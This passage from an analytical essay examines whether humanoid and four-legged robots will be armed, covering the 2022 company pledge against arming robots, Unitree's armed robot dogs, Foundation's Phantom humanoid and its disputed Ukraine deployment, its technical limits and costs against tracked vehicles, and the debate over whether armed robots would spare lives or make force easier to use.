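No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons or humanoid soldiers, but the general laws of war apply to both and require armies to distinguish combatants from civilians. According to Politis, Guterres had wanted a binding ban by 2026 on weapons that operate without human control.

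The last big chance for progress that year was a week-long conference in Geneva in November under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) argued beforehand that a failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of a legally binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

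But the convention works by consensus, so a large majority is not enough. The United States was among the countries that opposed a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, and the conference ended without that mandate early on 21 November.

*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) gives two very different accounts of what the delegates agreed on. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the talks, announced a mandate to begin drafting an instrument to regulate the use of lethal autonomous weapons and called it a significant step forward. The Swiss news service Swissinfo called the result a minimal consensus and reported that Stop Killer Robots was disappointed.

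Both accounts can be accurate. After more than a decade of talks, governments have agreed for the first time to start drafting a text, but not that it will be binding or ban anything. The ministry also spoke of regulating use, and an agreement limited to use would restrain armies but might leave a company like Foundation free to develop and test an autonomous Phantom. Any member state could still block the final text under the consensus rule.

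## Does restraint by some companies keep weapons off robots?

Governments have no treaty on armed robots, and the American state bills have stalled, so for now a general-purpose robot stays unarmed mainly because its maker and owner want it unarmed. Pathak thinks refusing to arm robots is pointless because nobody else refuses. The signatories of the 2022 letter think company promises, backed by laws, can limit misuse.

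People who argue about the letter tend to run together three claims:

- The companies that signed it do not arm their own robots or help others to.
- It stops other people from arming those companies' robots.
- It stops armed robots from existing.

The six signatories made promises only about their own conduct, and nobody seems to have caught five of them breaking those promises. The sixth, Unitree, is a harder case because other people have armed its robots several times. Robots with guns existed before the letter and have become more common since.

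### Ghost Robotics

In October 2021, a year before the letter, the gun maker SWORD International showed a rifle mounted on the back of a robot dog at an army trade show in Washington. The dog was a Vision 60 from Ghost Robotics, a Philadelphia company that let SWORD, its partner, mount the gun and did not sign the letter.

Ghost has done well without signing. Martina reported for Reuters in August 2026 that the company had shipped about 1,000 Vision 60 robot dogs, which sell for more than $165,000 each. Its first customer was the command that oversees the Navy SEALs. In 2024 the South Korean firm LIG Defense & Aerospace bought 60 percent of Ghost for $240 million.

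Ghost's customers, mostly armed forces and government agencies, use its robots for surveillance and search in harsh environments. The signatories could have sold robots for all of that work, so they seem to have lost fewer military sales by refusing to arm robots than one might expect, at least so far.

### Unitree's robots with guns on them

Unitree, the Chinese signatory, sells its Go2 robot dog for $1,600, so arming a robot no longer takes much money. The South China Morning Post reported an early case in 2022. Martina describes the later ones, as does Kharon, a firm that investigates sanctions and security risks.

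| Date | Who displayed or used it | Robot | Weapon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | An exhibitor at a Moscow arms fair | A dog that looks like Unitree's Go1 | Rocket launcher | South China Morning Post |
| September 2023 | US Marines | Go1 | Rocket launcher, for remote firing | Martina |
| May 2024 | Chinese army, in drills with Cambodia | B1, a larger model | Automatic rifle | Martina |
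| April 2025 | Chinese army, in a propaganda video | Go2 | Automatic rifle | Kharon |
| July 2025 | A vocational college in Chongqing | Two Unitree dogs | A rifle on one, a rocket launcher on the other | Kharon |

(Kharon puts the Marines' test in November 2023.)

The Moscow robot appeared two months before Unitree signed the letter, and only its looks connect it to the company. The Chinese army's robots are easier to identify, because Unitree's name is clearly visible on the dog in the Cambodian drills, according to AOL's *Meet the Chinese army’s latest weapon*, a copy of a Guardian article. The army showed off its robots on the first day of the drills, as Se (2024) reports in *China shows off robot 'dogs of war' in Cambodia drills*, and it called its 2025 video "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come".

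Unitree's position has barely changed since 2022, when its co-founder Chen Li said all its products were for civilians and that it did not support military uses. After the Cambodian drills, it denied supplying the Chinese army, according to ThePrint, which cites the Financial Times. In August 2025 it said third parties had made all the military modifications, according to ThreatBeat's *The hidden system turning Chinese tech companies into military suppliers*. In a January 2026 press release, Unitree (2026) still called itself a "civilian robotics company".

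A company's restraint may well not keep weapons off its robots. The Marines mounted a rocket launcher on a Unitree robot dog, presumably without the company's help, so soldiers can apparently arm one themselves. The Guardian's reporter thought the robot dog in Cambodia looked like an ordinary consumer product with a rifle bolted on top.

But Unitree also promised to review, when possible, how its customers intended to use its robots, and its record on this looks poor. In documents from December 2022, two months after the pledge, Kharon found that North University of China, which does weapons research for the army, had bought Unitree products for the stated purpose of "weapon science and technology". At least eight of Unitree's university customers hold licences for classified defence research and manufacturing. In March 2025, ten months after the Cambodian footage, Tongji University bought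 $1.15 million worth of Unitree products, including ten humanoids. Tongji has a record of bidding for army contracts, though it said the robots were for research and student training.

None of these sales proves that Unitree helped anyone arm a robot. A weapons laboratory may only want to study how the robot walks, and a reseller may have handled the order. But if the buyer put the word "weapon" in the paperwork, a review was probably possible.

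Unitree may also be less free to speak than the other signatories. In March 2025, China brought in rules restricting what people can publish about the military. Austin Wang, a political scientist at RAND, told Kharon that even if Unitree knew how the army used its robots, it could not say so without breaking the law. Its silence about the details and its denials are therefore poor evidence of its guilt or innocence.

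Americans can also buy an armed robot that Unitree apparently made. Boston Dynamics' chief lawyer told a House subcommittee in June that Throwflame's flamethrower dog is "obviously a white-labelled Unitree robot" (Fiorillo, 2026, *Testimony of Jason Fiorillo*), meaning that Unitree made it and Throwflame sells it under its own name. He works for a competitor of Unitree, but if he is right, a company that signed the letter built the robot that carries the flamethrower, though it may not have known what Throwflame would do with it.

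So the letter has not stopped other people from arming a signatory's products. The US government has begun to restrict Unitree by law because the company is Chinese, not because people put guns on its robots. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree to a list of Chinese military companies, and in July the Federal Communications Commission banned imports of future foreign-made humanoids and robot dogs. Neither measure would stop a Marine or a hobbyist from arming an American robot.

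Unitree is also an accidental test of the signatories' belief that armed robots damage trust in unarmed ones. Its dogs carried rifles on Chinese state television in 2024 and 2025. In 2025 it sold more than 18,000 robot dogs and 5,500 humanoids, and by August 2026 it was worth about $9 billion. Customers do not seem to have minded much. (Many of them are universities, though, which are probably less nervous than a family choosing a robot for the kitchen, and nobody knows how many more it would have sold without the rifles.)

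### Armed humanoids in Russia and China

Pathak's case for arming Phantom depends on what rival countries are doing with humanoids, so robot dogs are only indirect evidence for it.

Russia showed an armed humanoid long before Foundation existed. In April 2017 Dmitry Rogozin, then a deputy prime minister, posted a video of a robot called FEDOR firing pistols with both hands. He insisted that Russia was not building a Terminator. Russia sent FEDOR to the International Space Station in 2019, which suggests that shooting was not the robot's main purpose.

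China has come close more recently. On 3 December 2026 the military channel of CCTV, the state broadcaster, showed a man-sized combat robot from Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer. The robot crawled, placed a dummy demolition charge and guided three four-legged robots (Noude, 2026, *La Chine dévoile un robot soldat humanoïde qui dirige des chiens-robots*). The South Korean news site iNews24 reported the next day that it wore a helmet and body armour, and that there are prototypes for engineering, reconnaissance and defence against chemical and nuclear hazards. It is not known whether any combat unit has one. According to People's Daily, the robot will debut publicly at the Zhuhai air show, which runs from 7 to 13 December.

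Whether this counts as arming the robot depends on what the charge is for, since army engineers use explosives to clear obstacles as well as to kill people. The Norinco robot is therefore about as armed as Phantom was when it loaded a mortar, or slightly less.

The humanoid's four-legged companions may carry guns. iNews24 calls them robot wolves, and the Chinese army has wolves that carry guns, according to The Star's *Dogs of war* (2025). Norinco also makes the armed wolves. Futurism's *Two Wolves* reports that a soldier controls them remotely and that they can hit targets up to 100 metres away. If its companions had guns, the humanoid would be helping to direct armed robots without holding a weapon itself.

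The best evidence on China's plans comes from Baptista, whose Reuters investigation of September 2026 drew on more than 100 procurement notices, studies, patents and other documents. He found no evidence that China had deployed an armed humanoid with an operational army unit. He did find plenty of preparation:

- In May 2025 the army issued a tender for a humanoid robot. A notice four months later sought a system to help humanoids perceive things and handle them skilfully.
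- In August 2025 researchers at a military university described six combat robots, some possibly humanoid, clearing a building room by room alongside soldiers. They expected the equipment to be available within five to ten years.
- In June 2026 the army budgeted about $300,000 for a system to collect and label training data for humanoids.

In August 2026, Norinco was also promoting an earlier humanoid called Fuxi for reconnaissance and patrols. An operator can control its movements remotely in real time, according to Global Times' *NORINCO to debut Fuxi special-purpose humanoid robot* (2026).

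Videos are a much less reliable guide. DW checked one that appeared to show Chinese robot soldiers with rifles and found that it was AI-generated. In the video, a robot reloads its gun, and two seconds later the magazine is gone. The Chinese army itself has released an AI-generated montage of humanoids and robot dogs overwhelming Taiwan.

Pathak is right that China is working towards humanoid soldiers, and American restraint has not prevented it. Baptista traces the Chinese interest to 2024, before Foundation had said anything publicly about weapons, so American efforts to arm robots did not start the Chinese work.

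He seems to be wrong that China is not having the same debate. In July 2025 the Chinese army's newspaper discussed how a robot might get permission to fire on a person once a human had verified the target, which is close to human sign-off. In March 2026 the defence ministry said that AI weapons should stay under human control. Bela reports in *PLA unveils motion-controlled fight robot to 13 foreign militaries* that cadets also discussed the ethical limits of military AI, at an event where the army demonstrated a robot that copied a soldier's fighting moves. The government may still act differently from what it says.

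### Is Foundation alone?

WIRED calls Foundation "unique in its targeting of the military market". This is a problem for Pathak's position, because if no other company were holding back, Foundation should have more competitors.

Some other developers are also willing to build humanoids for soldiers. In 2025 the US Army started a competition called xTechHumanoids to develop "militarized humanoid capabilities". Possible roles include reconnaissance, clearing obstacles, handling hazardous materials, and offensive and defensive missions in cities. Up to ten finalists were due to test their systems with military experts in 2026. If the Army filled all ten places, at least nine teams besides Foundation were willing to do this work.

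A company that enters the Army's contest isn't necessarily willing to arm its robots, since a signatory could build one to clear obstacles and still keep its promise. The prize is also small. The Army set aside up to $1.25 million for follow-on contracts, enough to buy about a dozen Phantoms.

Semafor counts both Scout AI and Foundation among the start-ups trying to build robot armies for the Pentagon. The two compete for military money, but Scout's software goes into vehicles and drones, not the sort of robot the letter is about.

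A closer match is in Ukraine. On 26 September 2026 the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov told a technology conference in Lviv that the country needed a "new Manhattan Project" for robots. He calls the plan the Army of Robots, after the Army of Drones he started in 2022. He told Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots*, that he eventually wants robots to replace the infantry. He wants a first confirmed battlefield result from a "humanoid-like" robot by about the end of March 2027. He also wants an assault within a year of the plan's launch in which robots do the most dangerous parts with no infantry beside them.

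Fedorov goes further than Pathak, who has talked mostly about sending robots in ahead of soldiers, but their reasons are similar. Fedorov wants to spare soldiers the worst jobs at the front and to field such robots before Russia, which has a bigger army and more factories.

There are reasons to doubt the timetable. Fedorov is no longer a minister, so he cannot order the army to take part. He illustrated the plan with an AI-generated clip, and Livingstone notes that Ukraine does not yet use most of the robots it shows, including humanoids, in combat. To save time, he plans to start with companies whose weapons soldiers have already tested. That favours wheeled and tracked robots, which already carry supplies and evacuate the wounded in Ukraine. The term "humanoid-like" also gives him some latitude to use robots that are not strictly humanoid.

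Foundation is the most open about weapons among American humanoid makers, but governments and their suppliers elsewhere have similar aims. It is also the clearest example of a humanoid company changing its mind about weapons since 2024. None of the six signatories appears to have withdrawn its signature.

Boston Dynamics has changed its emphasis. Fiorillo told Congress in June 2026 that a robot that can get around complicated places "will eventually be useful in the battlefield". He cited Chinese robot dogs with machine guns as one reason to support the American robotics industry, and he wanted government agencies to buy more robots, including for defence. His company already supplies American and allied forces, which use its robots to deal with improvised bombs, guard sites and enter dangerous places.

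None of this breaks the pledge, since all the jobs Fiorillo listed are unarmed. He also asked for "clear prohibitions on misuse", but that phrase is a small part of a long argument about competing with China. He does not mention the 2022 letter in his testimony, even where he criticises Unitree for its apparent military ties, which would have been an obvious place to bring it up.

Boston Dynamics' record is the best evidence that the pledge restrains any company. The company has military customers and a suitable robot, and its rival Ghost accepted a gun on its robot, but there is no sign that Boston Dynamics has armed any of its own. Agility's record is less informative, because a company that sells warehouse robots may never have had a serious offer to arm them.

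### Keeping a promise that others break

The signatories' best reply is that a norm can be worth keeping even when some people break it. Some doctors sell prescriptions to addicts, but that doesn't mean other doctors should. Companies that refuse to arm robots can also make misuse slower and more expensive, even if they can't end it.

Drug companies offer a rough precedent. From 2011 several of them stopped American prisons from buying their products for executions. Some states ran short of drugs and postponed executions. Others turned to small pharmacies that mix drugs to order, and in 2024 Alabama used nitrogen gas instead. The refusals made executions harder but did not end them.

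Those companies had more leverage than a robot maker because a prison needs a new dose for each execution and the companies could control distributors through contracts. An army can buy a robot dog once, through a reseller, and keep it. To get a similar effect, a signatory would have to go beyond the letter, for example by forbidding resale and refusing spare parts and software updates to anyone who had armed its robots.

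The refusal might have more effect on humanoids than on robot dogs, since an army can bolt a gun to a robot dog without the maker's help. A humanoid has to learn to handle a rifle, and WIRED describes that kind of handling as a major unsolved problem. If the company that solves it will not train its robots on weapons, an army has to do the training itself. The Chinese tenders for handling systems and training data suggest that at least one army intends to. The refusal would then delay armed humanoids, perhaps by a few years, and only if other companies did not sell the skill.

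Unitree's denials may be another sign that the norm has some influence, since a company that saw nothing wrong with armed robots would not need to blame third parties. But Unitree might have issued the same denials without the letter, because it has customers in the United States and had good reason to fear American restrictions, which came anyway.

Pathak could reply that a promise with such modest effects is not worth much, but that would greatly weaken his charge that the refusal only "sounds virtuous". If people will arm robots whatever Boston Dynamics does, then the American military can get armed robots without Boston Dynamics, as the Marines did with a Chinese robot dog and a rocket launcher, and the refusal deprives soldiers of very little.

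He could answer that humanoids are different because so few American companies make them. Chinese manufacturers shipped about 95 percent of the world's humanoids in 2025, according to BofA Global Research figures quoted by Baptista. If most American makers refuse to arm theirs, the Pentagon has little choice of supplier. That is a fair point, but the pledge probably didn't cause the shortage of American makers. The researchers and analysts Martina interviewed blame Chinese subsidies, weak American supply chains and investors who prefer software. Unitree signed the same letter as Boston Dynamics and still outsells every American humanoid maker.

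## Can a humanoid robot do a soldier's work?

Arming humanoids is an urgent question only if they could soon be useful in a fight. Phantom is almost useless in one today. No outsider appears to have seen it do a soldier's job reliably, and Foundation's claim to have tested it in Ukraine is probably false. It is harder to say how long Phantom will remain this limited, because humanoids got much better at running in 2026 but their hands were still a serious problem.

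### How Phantom works

The MK-1 weighs 80 kg, walks at up to 6.1 km/h and has 29 degrees of freedom (separate joint movements), as 刘 (2026) reports in *特朗普之子入局机器人赛道，联手AMD造人形机器人*. Its joints give way under a light push, which should help it cope with a knock or a bad foothold.

Reports of how much the robot can carry range from 20 to 40 kg. NewsNation gives 20 kg, and SecurityLab's Russian news item *Терминаторы выходят из фантастики* (2026) gives 23 to 27 kg. Tangermann's *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (2026) gives 80 pounds (36 kg), and 刘 gives 40 kg with both arms. If the 20 kg figure is for one arm, that would explain part of the difference.

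Phantom navigates using cameras in its helmet that see in all directions. *Two Phantom Units Deployed to Ukraine Frontline*, an anonymous and not very reliable article from Robotics Press, reports that the robot has no lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Leaving lidar out saves money and weight.

Foundation's AI system, Cortex, combines two models. A person sets a goal, such as moving boxes, and a "reasoning model" that has been given examples of the task turns the goal into a plan. A "world model" then predicts how the surroundings will respond to each movement. It learns from internet videos and from the robot's own experience. In a BBC report reprinted by Hiru News, the reporter found Phantom playing with children's blocks to gain that experience.

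A person can also take over completely, as a visitor did with a headset in the hands-on that EY copied. Anyone judging a video of Phantom therefore needs to know who was in control. If a person was steering, the video is evidence about the motors and hands, but not about whether Cortex could do the same job alone.

The robot that the BBC saw in June 2026 had no battery and was far from able to do a soldier's work. According to *자기 몸무게만큼 짐 운반…90kg '괴력 휴머노이드'* (이, 2026), Foundation unveiled the MK-2 on 18 November and designed it to fix most of the MK-1's faults.

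| | MK-1 | MK-2, by Foundation's account |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 175 to 180 cm | 183 cm |
| Weight | About 80 kg | About 88 kg |
| Load | 20 to 40 kg, depending on the source | Up to 90 kg, close to the body |
| Running time | No battery in the robot the BBC saw | 4 to 6 hours |
| Weather | No protection from dust or water | Dust-tight, and survives a brief dip in water |
| After a fall | Stays down | Gets up by itself |
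| Hands | Weak and clumsy, without proper wrists | New hands with wrists, as Pathak promised in June |

Foundation has published recordings of the MK-2 lifting loads on a test rig and working in water and dust. SecurityLab points out that nobody independent has checked that it can carry the full load in bad weather. Production is not due to start until early 2027.

The MK-2 comes with a new version of Cortex that learns by watching people. Foundation says 60 demonstrations can be enough to teach it a single operation, according to InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026). That would be quick, but the figure doesn't cover how often the robot succeeds afterward, or how it handles a crate that is wet, dented or upside down.

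### Did Phantom go to Ukraine?

The story began with Campbell's feature in Time. Foundation told the magazine that it had sent two MK-1s to Ukraine in February 2026, initially to support reconnaissance at the front, as Levytska (2026) reports in *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company*. United24 Media's *Humanoid Robot Soldiers Have Arrived in Ukraine* repeated the claim as news and relied on Foundation's word, although the outlet was well placed to confirm the delivery because the Ukrainian government backs it.

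The claim then grew. At the end of May, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots*, Pathak told CNBC that the tests had American government support, that Ukrainian officials had taken part, and that the robots had mostly done logistics in dangerous areas. Within days, RBC-Ukraine's *Robots in real war* (2026) described successful battlefield tests. In June, Pathak told the BBC that Ukraine's military was then testing two units. By September, according to Tangermann, Pathak was saying that Phantoms had helped move larger objects in Ukraine.

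All these reports go back to Foundation's founders, so their number adds nothing to the evidence. In November Focal News published three pieces of evidence against the claim:

- Craig Smith, a journalist who travelled with Foundation's team, said the robots never crossed the border.
- Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology organisation, confirmed that no demonstrations had taken place.
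- LeBlanc said by email that he had not meant to imply that Foundation had "actually delivered a demo".

LeBlanc's email damages the claim most, because he had every reason to defend it. He concedes only that there was no demonstration, though, and does not say where the robots were. Smith can speak only for the trip he was on, and a Ukrainian brigade could have tried out a robot without telling Brave1, so a later, private test remains possible. But four months after two MK-1s had supposedly gone to the front, the BBC saw an MK-1 that had no battery or weatherproofing and could not get up after a fall. Unless the two robots were much better than that one, they would have been very little use there.

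LeBlanc went to Ukraine himself, according to *American Humanoid Robots to Battle Russian Soldiers on Ukrainian Frontline*. Most likely, the robots stopped before the border and the people went on without them.

LeBlanc's email is the only reply from Foundation that Focal News reports, and Pathak does not seem to have withdrawn his statements. Ten days after the Focal News article, InternetUA was still reporting that the Ukrainian trials had shown the need for stronger joints, longer running time and the ability to get up after a fall. Foundation could have learned all of this in its San Francisco workshop, where Time's reporter saw Phantoms fall over.

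Foundation's other field experience is also thin. It had deployed about ten robots by September, some of them with the Air Force, according to Tangermann. The company also says its robots helped produce more than 24,000 cars in 2025, according to 刘. But if a robot moves parts on an assembly line, the company can count every car that comes off that line, so the number measures the factory's output rather than the robot's skill.

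### Fifteen minutes with a mortar shell

The evidence on mortar loading is better. The video from May 2026 shows a Phantom loading a mortar, and ntv's *Eric Trumps humanoide Kampfroboter kommen näher* (2026) includes a photograph of the same task. Focal News reports that in July a visitor watched the MK-1 try for 15 minutes to load a mortar shell without succeeding. A trained crew can load a light mortar a dozen times a minute.

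Loading a mortar is harder than it looks. The robot has to pick up a smooth, heavy shell, turn it tail-down and bring it over a tube only slightly wider than the shell. It then has to let go cleanly and move its hands out of the way, because on many mortars the shell fires as soon as it hits the bottom of the tube. A person does most of this with the wrist and by feel, and the BBC's reporter found that the MK-1 had no proper wrists.

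The video and the failed attempt don't contradict each other. A robot that succeeds once in twenty tries can still produce a good video, since the company can leave out the failures. One afternoon is also a small sample, and the robot may have done better on other days. To show how reliably Phantom can load the mortar, Foundation would have to publish how many times it tried and how many times it succeeded. Even a perfect record would be evidence only about loading, because someone else had set up and aimed the mortar.

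Scott Patterson, who spent 11 years in the Marines and now runs a laundry-robot company, had a more basic objection when he saw the video. "You just make an auto turret," he told the reporter. A machine that only loads mortars doesn't need legs, a head or fingers. LeBlanc would presumably answer that the army already owns many ordinary mortars, but a loading arm bolted beside each one would still be much simpler to build than a humanoid.

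### What the experts think is hard

Robert Griffin, the humanoid researcher at IHMC, offers a useful view because he wants humanoids to work and has inside knowledge of part of Phantom's technology. He sees value in using them to reduce the risk to soldiers. To illustrate the difficulty, he gives the example of a robot that has to jump through a window of unknown height, land on uneven ground and immediately find its way around an unfamiliar building.

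**Walking.** With every step, a two-legged robot puts its whole weight on one foot. For a fully loaded MK-2, that would be about 178 kg. A factory floor will hold, but in rubble a brick may roll under the foot, and the robot has a fraction of a second to detect this and put the other foot somewhere better. A tracked vehicle spreads its weight over a large area and is stable when standing still.

Cameras struggle in smoke, dust and darkness, which all tend to be present when people are fighting over a house. Software can also fail to recognise what the cameras capture. Griffin says that soldiers have fooled AI systems by somersaulting or putting cardboard boxes over their heads. An armed robot that fails to recognise a soldier could be attacked, but it would be much worse if the robot mistook a resident for a soldier and fired.

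**Grasping.** Companies hope that robots will learn to use their hands by watching videos of people. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, which supplied tracked bomb-disposal robots to the American military, objects to this approach in a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He argues that people rely heavily on touch when they handle things, and video doesn't record touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and nobody has a good way to collect what they sense, let alone train a robot on it.

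If he is right, 60 demonstrations won't help much with a rifle's stiff safety catch unless the robot can also feel the catch move. The best reply is that a robot doesn't have to work a rifle the way a person does, and with good enough cameras and enough practice it might learn to do so mostly by sight. But Griffin, too, thinks it's an open question whether Foundation can build hands that handle a weapon made for people.

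The MK-2's battery holds 3 kilowatt-hours. Running for four to six hours on that would leave an average of 500 to 750 watts for the motors, cameras and computer combined. Griffin says that running time is a problem for every humanoid company and that six hours would be "very impressive". Carrying a full load would drain the battery sooner, and someone near the front has to recharge it.

**Jamming.** Robotics Press argues that a Phantom cut off from its operator by Russian jamming would become "an expensive static target". Wheeled and tracked robots also depend on a link, so they are vulnerable to jamming too. Humanoids have an extra problem indoors, where thick walls weaken radio signals and a trailing cable can snag on the stairs. Foundation plans to use an AMD processor in the MK-2, and more onboard computing would help it keep walking without a link. Whether it should also keep shooting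 without one is part of the debate over human sign-off.

These difficulties also compound over a mission, so a robot that does well in demonstrations of single tasks can still fail often at the whole job. Suppose that searching a house takes ten steps, such as crossing the yard, opening the door and climbing the stairs. A robot that succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time would complete the whole search only about 60 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it would complete about 90 percent of searches.

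### How far away is it?

Giuseppe Loianno, who runs a robotics laboratory at Berkeley, told Focal News that the technology is "a decade or even more" behind what the market expects. Dean Fankhauser of Robozaps, which advises on and sells humanoids, is slightly more hopeful. He told the BBC that today's commercial models can barely manage warehouse packing, let alone open a door, but that this might change in five or ten years. The anonymous roboticist in WIRED thinks it already makes sense to send a robot through the door first and is surprised that nobody has fielded one.

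The WIRED roboticist and Loianno may disagree less than it seems. The roboticist could be right about a scout, a remote-controlled robot that goes in first to locate the gunman. It needs good legs and cameras but hardly needs hands. Loianno could be right about a robot soldier that has to search the house by itself, tell a gunman from a frightened resident and shoot accurately. That robot needs everything on Griffin's list.

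The robotics results of 2026 are a reason to give less weight to forecasts that humanoid legs will take many years to develop. Walia (2026) reports in *China is exploring humanoid robots for war* that a humanoid called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in under nine seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, faster than Usain Bolt's world record. The winning time a year earlier was 21.5 seconds, and few people who watched that race would have predicted such an improvement. Another team was preparing a humanoid to climb Mount Everest, according to *Humanoid Robot Preparing to Climb Mount Everest* (Wilkins, 2026), but preparation doesn't show that the robot can make the climb.

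A running track is flat, dry and empty, so the sprint is better evidence about the robot's motors and balance than about its ability to cross rubble, and it is no evidence of how well the robot can use its hands.

Humanoid shipments also rose 45 percent from the previous quarter in the third quarter of 2026, to more than 16,000, according to Counterpoint Research figures on HumanoidMegaHub. But most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and other public venues, where a robot can entertain people without being very reliable. The same site reports that Amazon's 62-billion-parameter AI model for robots is already running on 500 machines. This matters more in the long run, because a model that learns from hundreds of robots at work gets the kind of practice that Phantom gets from a box of blocks.

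A remotely steered humanoid that can get into a damaged building and look around might be only two or three years away, so Loianno's estimate of a decade looks too long for that job. A decade seems a reasonable guess for a humanoid that can fight there alone, though if robot hands improved the way sprinting robots have, that would be a good reason to shorten it.

### Phantom against a tracked vehicle

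Ukraine's uncrewed ground vehicles carried out more than 7,000 operations in January 2026, or about 225 a day, according to Brave1 data in eWeek's *Humanoid Military Robots Deployed to Ukraine for Battlefield Testing*. Most were supply runs, the work that Foundation says Phantom can do first, so these vehicles are Phantom's real competitor.

The TerMIT, a low tracked vehicle that Ukrainian units use widely, makes a fair comparison. Its figures below are approximate, and its price varies with the equipment. Foundation gives no range for the MK-2, so the table uses a generous estimate, based on walking at the MK-1's top speed until the battery runs out. The MK-2's price is also uncertain, since Politis reported about $100,000 for military buyers, while 刘 reported that Pathak quoted $300,000.

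| | Phantom MK-2 | TerMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Load | 90 kg | 300 kg |
| Range | 24 to 37 km at the very most | 20 km |
| Price | $100,000 to $300,000 | $15,000 |
| Price per kilogram of load | $1,100 to $3,300 | $50 |
| Missions in Ukraine, January 2026 | None confirmed | A share of more than 7,000 |

Range is the one line on which Phantom does well, and that figure is the least certain.

On a supply run, the price per kilogram of payload matters most, because the enemy destroys many of these machines. Suppose an army has to move 900 kg of water and ammunition to a trench and loses one machine in every ten trips. The TerMIT needs three trips, with an expected loss of $4,500, while Phantom needs ten, with an expected loss of at least $100,000. The ratio is the same at any loss rate, as long as both machines share it. Phantom might be destroyed more often, though, since it is 183 cm tall and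 the TerMIT would barely reach its waist.

The result would hold even if a TerMIT cost five times as much, since Phantom would still be more than four times as expensive per kilogram. It would also hold if Foundation one day sold a Phantom for the $20,000 that Pathak hopes it will cost to build.

Amir (2026), in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, similarly concludes that although Ukraine is interested in combat humanoids, short-term costs and technical limits favour simpler wheeled machines that factories can mass-produce. Fankhauser adds that four-legged robots cross rough ground faster and more efficiently than humanoids, so humanoids are not the obvious replacement even where wheels fail.

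### Where legs and hands would help

A humanoid robot is worth its price only for jobs that a drone or a robot dog cannot do, in places that a vehicle cannot reach. There are fewer such jobs than Foundation suggests. A small drone can look through a window. Robot dogs can climb stairs, and some have an arm and can open doors. Tracked bomb-disposal robots have been placing explosives for decades.

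The strongest case for a humanoid is probably rescuing a wounded soldier from a cellar. A tracked vehicle can reach the front door but can't go down the steps. A robot dog can go down them but can't lift a man. Pathak says the MK-2 is strong enough to pick up a human, which may be true for some people. But a soldier who weighs 80 kg and wears 15 kg of armour is over its limit, so someone would have to take the armour off first. The robot would then have to climb the steps with almost its own weight against its chest. If Foundation could make that work, armies would have a good reason to buy Phantoms.

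Hands would also help a robot operate existing equipment that is too varied to automate piece by piece, such as the valves in a factory full of chlorine.

The human shape helps much less with shooting. A rifle on a tracked robot sits on a heavy base, and the software can measure exactly where the barrel points. When a humanoid holds the rifle, every joint from the ankle to the wrist adds a small error, and the recoil pushes at the top of a tall, narrow body. An error of one degree moves the shot by almost 90 cm at 50 metres, enough to hit the person standing next to the target.

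This makes arming Phantom look like an odd place to start. The jobs that suit a humanoid best are mostly unarmed, and the 2022 letter allows signatories to do them. Agility may already have begun, since a 4 December headline on HumanoidMegaHub described its warehouse robot Digit as joining the Air Force. Pathak's strongest reply is that some gunmen are at the top of a staircase, where a tracked robot can't follow. In July Phantom could not get a shell into a tube, and this job would require a humanoid to climb the stairs under fire, recognise the right person and shoot accurately.

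## Would armed robots spare lives or make force easier to use?

If engineers solve these problems, an army could send an armed humanoid up the stairs instead of a soldier. Pathak thinks such robots would save soldiers and civilians and deter enemies from starting wars. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots thinks autonomous weapons of any shape make it easier to go to war, according to a BBC report that Hiru News reprinted. Her argument applies equally to a robot that a soldier steers from a bunker, because in both cases the army has none of its own people in the room.

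Foundation's reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Robots take over the most dangerous jobs, so fewer of the army's own soldiers die.
2. A robot can go into a building after one person, so the commander doesn't have to bomb it and fewer civilians die.
3. Enemies see an army that can fight at little cost to itself, expect to lose and don't attack.
4. So each operation kills fewer people, and there are fewer wars.

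Her side's reasoning, spelled out, is this:

1. Robots take over the most dangerous jobs, so fewer of the army's own soldiers die.
2. Dead soldiers are a large part of what turns voters against a war, so a government that expects none faces less opposition.
3. It therefore uses force in disputes that it would otherwise have settled or left alone.
4. So there are more operations, and more people die on the receiving end.

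Both sides assume that armed robots would make a government's soldiers safer. Foundation assumes that the government would then carry out the same missions with less bloodshed, while its opponents assume that it would take on more missions, but a government could easily do both.

### When safer raids kill more people

In a hypothetical example, an army carries out 100 house raids a year, in which 10 of its soldiers and 40 civilians die. Robots then replace the soldiers, so no soldiers die, and each raid kills half as many civilians.

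| | Raids | Soldiers killed | Civilians killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers go in | 100 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Robots go in, same number of raids | 100 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Robots go in, about twice as many raids | 220 | 0 | 44 | 44 |
| Robots go in, three times as many raids | 300 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

Deaths per raid fall from 0.5 to 0.2, so total deaths rise only if the army conducts more than two and a half times as many raids. Civilian deaths exceed their old level once the number of raids more than doubles. At 220 raids, more civilians die than before, even though total deaths are lower.

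The result depends heavily on how well the robots spare civilians. If they are no better at it than soldiers, deaths per raid fall only to 0.4, and total deaths rise if there are more than 125 raids. The limit is also 125 if every raid kills one enemy fighter and those deaths are counted, because the original robots then reduce deaths per raid only from 1.5 to 1.2.

The example also assumes that the extra raids replace nothing. If some of them replaced air strikes, or stopped someone inside from killing others, the result would be more favorable to the robots.

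### What Americans say when no soldiers are at risk

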